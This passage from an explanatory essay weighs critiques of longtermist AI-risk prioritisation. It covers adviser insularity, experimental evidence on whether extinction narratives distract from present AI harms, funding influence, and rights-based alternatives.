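History matters more where claims rest on judgement. Nobody can check the claim that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk from AI, and 80,000 Hours bases its rankings partly on the views of advisers who share its values. If those advisers learned the subject from one another, their agreement may reflect a shared mistake. The insularity critique therefore weakens claims about how far AI should rank above other causes much more than it weakens the claim that advanced AI is dangerous.

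### Are present harms losing out?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The charge is that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction leaves less for discrimination by algorithms, misinformation and the treatment of workers.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

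That is good evidence against the charge as it applies to the public, but we can infer little from it about legislators, who don't have time for every problem. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the funder gained access, but not that Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

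Nobody has run a comparable test on funding. If Coefficient Giving cut its AI safety grants, the money would probably go to work on malaria, pandemics or farm animals, so those grants are not obviously taking money from work on algorithmic discrimination. But Loi and colleagues worry that a company can look responsible by paying for research on future superintelligence while it avoids responsibility for the products it sells now, and an experiment with headlines cannot test that.

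AlgorithmWatch would start from people's rights. It develops ways to assess how an AI system affects those rights before anyone uses it, and investigates data centres, election misinformation and the conditions of the workers who train AI. Crary would put effort into environmental, anti-racist and Indigenous movements, which she thinks were working for a liveable future long before the term "longtermism" existed. She also suspects that longtermists prefer AI to climate change because AI looks like a problem their technical tools can fix. Longtermists' records show less confidence in those tools than she suggests. 80,000 Hours scored AI lower on solvability than on any other criterion, and when Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, he was unsure how much useful work anyone could do yet.

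The two camps have moved somewhat closer. Loi and colleagues describe how violations of rights could lead to disaster by weakening democracies, which then cannot cooperate against larger threats. Longtermists who fear AI-enabled coups now have a similar worry, and both groups could support the same audit of a government's AI system. They would disagree if the audit found that the system reduced a catastrophic risk by violating some people's basic rights. AlgorithmWatch holds that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh such a violation, whereas a longtermist who maximises expected value would want to know how large the benefits were.
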